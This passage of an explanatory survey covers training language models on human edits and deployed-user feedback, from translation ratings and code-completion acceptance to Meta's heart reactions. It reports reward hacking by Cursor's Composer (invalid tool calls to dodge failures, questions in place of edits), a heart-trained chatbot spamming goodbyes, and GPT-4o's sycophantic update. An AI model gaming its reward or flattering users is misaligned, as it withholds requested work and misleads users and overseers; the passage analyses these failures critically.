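Neither study used span marks or trained a model on the revisions. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were used in training and needed no human marks, but they required a model much stronger than the one being trained. The missing experiment would give Llama the same prompts and loss and let it choose which spans to repair.

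### When people edit the text themselves

People can also write the repair themselves, which guarantees that someone has looked at it. This takes longer, as in the translation study, where correcting took about five times as long as marking.

An early example comes from models that describe images. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct false statements in about 1,400 responses, changing 2.65 segments in each on average. The corrected response and the original form a preference pair. In a variant of DPO, the log-probability of each response gives extra weight to the tokens that people changed:

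$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{\text{changed}} \log p(y_i)\Big]$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones, with $\gamma$ set to 5.

The abstract reports that this reduced the rate of false statements by 34.8%, but that figure covers only false statements about objects. In the full human evaluation, the share of responses with any false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of 26%. Half of that reduction came from fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images, which alone lowered the share to 65.1%.

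The extra weight on the corrected words made little difference. With ordinary DPO, 57.5% of the 146 responses were faulty, about three more responses than with the extra weight. This also shows that DPO can work on pairs that differ in only a few places. Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrected responses did about as well as 2,200 human preference judgements, but those judgements came from another project, so the texts differed as well as the kind of feedback.

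Professional writers are the best editors for style. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by trained writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. They trained reward models to prefer the edited version and to predict a quality score from 1 to 10. The best model picked the better text in 74.3% of pairs, averaged over five test sets. It scored 99.8% on a set that compared human writing with AI writing, but only 51.0% on ordinary users' choices between AI responses, which is no better than guessing.

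The reward model's response to single edits is more relevant here. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid all the edits in the test paragraphs, then applied them one by one. Each edit raised the median score by 0.2, although the model was trained only on paragraphs with no edits or all of them. So intermediate versions can improve steadily when experts make the changes, at least as scored by a model trained on such experts' edits. Nobody has shown the same for Llama's repairs.

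They also fine-tuned language models to imitate the writers by finding weak spans and replacing them with rewrites. The model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and versions that scored below the draft were excluded. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random edited version and the version with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. A typical automatic edit was barely better than no edit, and most of the improvement came from selecting the version with the highest reward. CH-Wang and colleagues used every repair sequence that passed their format check, without ranking alternatives by quality, so adding such a ranking may improve their method without more human work.

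Edits can also come from people who need the text for themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on them. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to reduce the amount of editing. If someone fixes only the worst sentence and leaves other weak ones, imitation teaches the model to write the weak ones, while a preference pair records only that the edit was an improvement. If they change nothing, there is no pair to learn from, but the third method counts the text as a success because the amount of editing is zero.

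Misra and colleagues prove that no single method is best for every user, so they train several models and choose among them during use. At step $t$ they pick the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{n} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

where $C$ is the total editing its answers have needed so far, $n$ is how often it has answered, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the system tries models it has used little. Across a range of settings in two tasks, this did better than relying on any one kind of feedback. The users were simulated, though, and a simulated user never leaves a mistake in place because they are in a hurry.

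## Feedback from users of deployed systems

A popular product has millions of users, and its developer can record what they click, keep or rate without paying annotators. Users also know what they were trying to do, which a hired annotator has to guess. But they haven't agreed to read carefully, they often leave mistakes in place, and the developer rarely learns why they reacted as they did.

### Star ratings of translations

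In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to train a translation system on ratings from eBay shoppers. When shoppers moved the mouse over a product title translated from English into Spanish, they saw the original and could rate the translation out of five stars. The study used 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

The shoppers' ratings were almost unrelated to translation quality. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers' scores. One title for bean seeds averaged 1.0 from shoppers and 4.66 from experts. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its photo or their purchase.

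The experts barely agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12), perhaps because many titles are strings of keywords. Three other annotators had the easier task of answering yes or no to whether a shopper's rating was right. They agreed more (a kappa of 0.45), but endorsed only 42.3% of the ratings.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Randomized ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
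| Learning from all of eBay's logged translations | 34.5 |
| Learning from those with five stars | 34.4 |
| Learning from a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

Real ratings worked no better as rewards than random ones. The system improved by about six points when it learned from translations that eBay's existing system had produced, but using only the five-star translations made no significant difference.

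Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with a signal from ordinary searches. When a shopper typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked a title, training rewarded each word in the title that also appeared in the query. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked a title that used "cerradura", another word for lock. The reward would favour "candado" instead.

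These rewards work like endorsements of single words, collected from about 164,000 searches without any extra effort by shoppers. With word rewards, 68.1% of query words appeared in the translated titles, compared with 63.2% after training on the same titles without them. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The rewards had to be combined with imitation, because on their own they would have taught the system to write titles containing only query words.

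### Accepting code as an endorsement

Code completion is the closest thing to span endorsement at scale. When a programmer pauses, the editor suggests a continuation, which the programmer can insert by pressing Tab or dismiss by continuing to type. Accepting a suggestion endorses a span of the model's output without adding a step to the programmer's work. But the system, not the programmer, sets where the span begins and ends.

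*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) analysed two weeks of data from 535 Microsoft programmers using GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool. The programmers accepted about one in five of 169,000 suggestions. Every suggestion takes time to read, so showing one is worthwhile only if the programmer is likely enough to accept it.

Let $V$ be the time it takes to check a suggestion, $W$ the time to write the code without help and $E$ the time to edit an accepted suggestion. Ignoring the time the system needs to produce it, a suggestion saves time on average if the probability of acceptance $p$ satisfies

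$$p > \frac{V}{W - E}$$

If checking takes 3 seconds, writing 15 and editing 3, the threshold is 25%.

### Training on accepted suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its completion model, Tab, directly on users' reactions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

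$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0, so the model gets the highest average reward if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold $t$, the reward would be $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one.

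Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion. Without this, training could favour fragments, because a programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than a whole function. Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with a model that predicted acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible length and found the version with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, this version was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems and was a single token for at least 40. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may themselves have been short, so this evidence is only suggestive.

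The update in Cursor's method has the same form as REINFORCE, with the user's reaction in place of a reward model's score. The update is an average over what the current model would do, so the method needs on-policy data. Suppose the old model suggested A nine times out of ten and B once, and an update reverses these proportions. The old log has nine reactions to A for every reaction to B, so an average over it weights the reactions by the old model's proportions instead of the current model's.

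Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time of the post. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, far more than any team of annotators could judge.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$ times as many), so the benefit was almost entirely that they had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss. These are the company's own figures, and Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code was any better.

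### What acceptance leaves out

People also accept code that is wrong. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 programming students with a completion tool that sometimes planted an unsuitable line, such as `count--`, which lowers a counter, when the student needed `count++`, which raises it. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts more suggestions will accept more planted ones unless they spot them. But it shows that frequent acceptance did not just reflect good suggestions.

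The students also often edited or deleted a suggestion immediately after pressing Tab to accept it. They did this 18.3 times on average, and left the suggestion unchanged 17.1 times. A system that records only the keystroke would count both as endorsements. A few very active students strongly affect these averages, so the proportion could be different in another class.

Users may later delete or change even a suggestion that they kept for the first few seconds. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's completion tool, 39% of accepted lines remained in the final program in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The study suggests that users grew more confident in the tool, which could raise retention even if the code did not improve.

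Developers can measure whether users keep suggested text as well as whether they accept it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Counting characters also makes it harder to raise the score by suggesting tiny fragments.

Rejection is just as ambiguous, because someone who keeps typing may have disliked the suggestion or never looked at it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) therefore counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. Feedback also depends on developers' habits. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted more in the past.

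What the programmer is doing may matter even more. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Acceptance therefore depends partly on the user's situation, which a training log doesn't record.

### Live training of a coding agent

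In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar method that Cursor uses for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands at a user's request. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product. Edits by the trained version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but they reflect more than a keystroke accepting an edit, because users kept the remaining edits through at least some further work on the project.

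Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One was to issue an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, but staying silent when in doubt is usually right for Tab because its users haven't asked for a suggestion, whereas Composer's users have asked for work.

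Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit the reward when real users are involved, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet. Users quickly notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but they may keep code with a hidden security flaw for months.

The company expects agents to work for hours before a user responds. It considers this feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user can judge a complete result. But a verdict on several hours of work covers many more steps, which makes credit assignment harder.

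### Heart reactions at Meta

Chatbot users don't press Tab to accept a response, so developers rely on optional reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-ups.

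The reward model P[Love] predicts whether a response would get a heart. Hearts were rare, so its million training examples included a larger share of responses with hearts, 10%. The other 900,000 responses counted as negative examples, though most of those users had probably just not reacted. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

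The reward model was better at comparing whole chatbots than individual responses. Across ten earlier versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Errors on individual responses largely cancel out in such an average. But Meta had not trained these versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score would stay reliable if a chatbot were trained to maximize it.

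Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. They also used reward models for helpfulness and safety to train all three.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted hearts, average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
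| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million responses. Its 95% interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the 9.7% increase is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

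The paper describes the drops in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter. If the scores are on the usual scale, the gap of 0.07 means that the baseline would win about 52% of comparisons with the moderate version, and the gap of 0.25 means that it would win about 56% with the aggressive one.

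Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version started ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

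This is a credit assignment error. The user may have given the heart for advice earlier in the conversation, but training the reward model credited it to the farewell. Han and colleagues note that a reaction could refer to an earlier message, though their test of binary labels didn't involve that problem. They split existing preference pairs into single responses and found that a reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs.

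The other changes were mostly in tone. Responses became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores, but they didn't test this.

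### How to interpret silence

Treating every missing reaction as a complaint is especially unfair when a user hardly ever reacts. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, tried to correct for this in a phone assistant made by OPPO, which suggests follow-up requests such as "Clear device cache". A click counted as a positive label on the set of suggestions, and no click as a negative one. The researchers trained on these labels with a weighted form of KTO, using weights based on how often each user clicks:

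$$w_{\text{click}} = 1 - \alpha \tanh\Big(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\Big), \qquad w_{\text{no click}} = 1 + \alpha \tanh\Big(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the user's click rate, $\mu$ is 7%, $s$ controls how quickly the weight changes and $\alpha$ is 0.25. For a user who clicks very often, a missing click gets a weight close to 1.25 and a click gets one close to 0.75. For a user who rarely clicks, a click gets more weight than a missing click.

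The company also gave more weight to clicks on suggestions that would operate a phone function, and ignored cases where users did not click them. It therefore used its own view of what users need as well as their clicks.

In a week-long test in April 2026, ordinary KTO raised the number of clicks by 3.5% over the untrained model, and the weighted version by 4.7%. Among users who seldom clicked, ordinary KTO lowered the click rate from 9.4% to 9.0%, while the weighted version kept it at about 9.5%. This fits the idea that the lack of a click from such users is mostly noise.

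The size of the benefit is uncertain. The weighted version got 1.2% more clicks than ordinary KTO in that week but 8.2% more in a separate test the following week, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Users clicked more even though an AI judge found slightly fewer of the weighted version's suggestions relevant to the conversation (95.7%, compared with 97.1% for the untrained model).

### The GPT-4o update

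On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, reported that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also used newer training data and changed the model's memory of past conversations.

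Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases memory also made the effect worse.

A small change in the weights given to different reward signals can make training encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.6 higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's total is 0.04 lower, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its total is 0.04 higher, so training encourages it. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

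The company's tests before the release didn't stop it. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share the bias of the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

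Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let some users try new versions earlier and give direct feedback.

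Because several changes acted together, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence of how user reactions affect a model, since its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. It found a more cheerful tone and more goodbyes, but didn't measure whether the model agreed with users when they were wrong.

### Where span marks would help

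Feedback from users has three separate problems. Few users respond, those who do often reward what pleases them immediately, and people accept incorrect statements. Having users mark spans could reduce the second problem, but it would probably make even fewer of them respond and do little to stop them from accepting errors.

When a user hearts a whole message, the developer can't tell whether the user liked the useful advice or the warm goodbye after it. If the user highlighted only the advice, the goodbye would get no reward. Highlights could also separate a compliment from the substance of an answer, so a developer could leave praise out of the reward. But some users would highlight the compliment because they enjoyed it. If the developer trained on those highlights without checking them, the model would learn flattery more efficiently than it would from a thumbs-up.

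Highlighting a passage takes more effort than tapping a heart, and users tap a heart on only one message in a thousand. The few who highlighted anything might also be unlike other users. Code completion avoids this problem because accepting a span is part of the task. A writing assistant could similarly record, with users' consent, which of its sentences they keep in a letter they send, but they may keep a sentence because they are in a hurry.

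More precise marks won't help much when the user can't tell that something is wrong, as with the evaluators who approved wrong answers under time pressure. The students in the study by Hutchison and colleagues judged one line at a time, and some still accepted planted errors. Later evidence, such as whether the code passes its tests or stays in the project, is a better check on correctness than a more precise mark made at acceptance.
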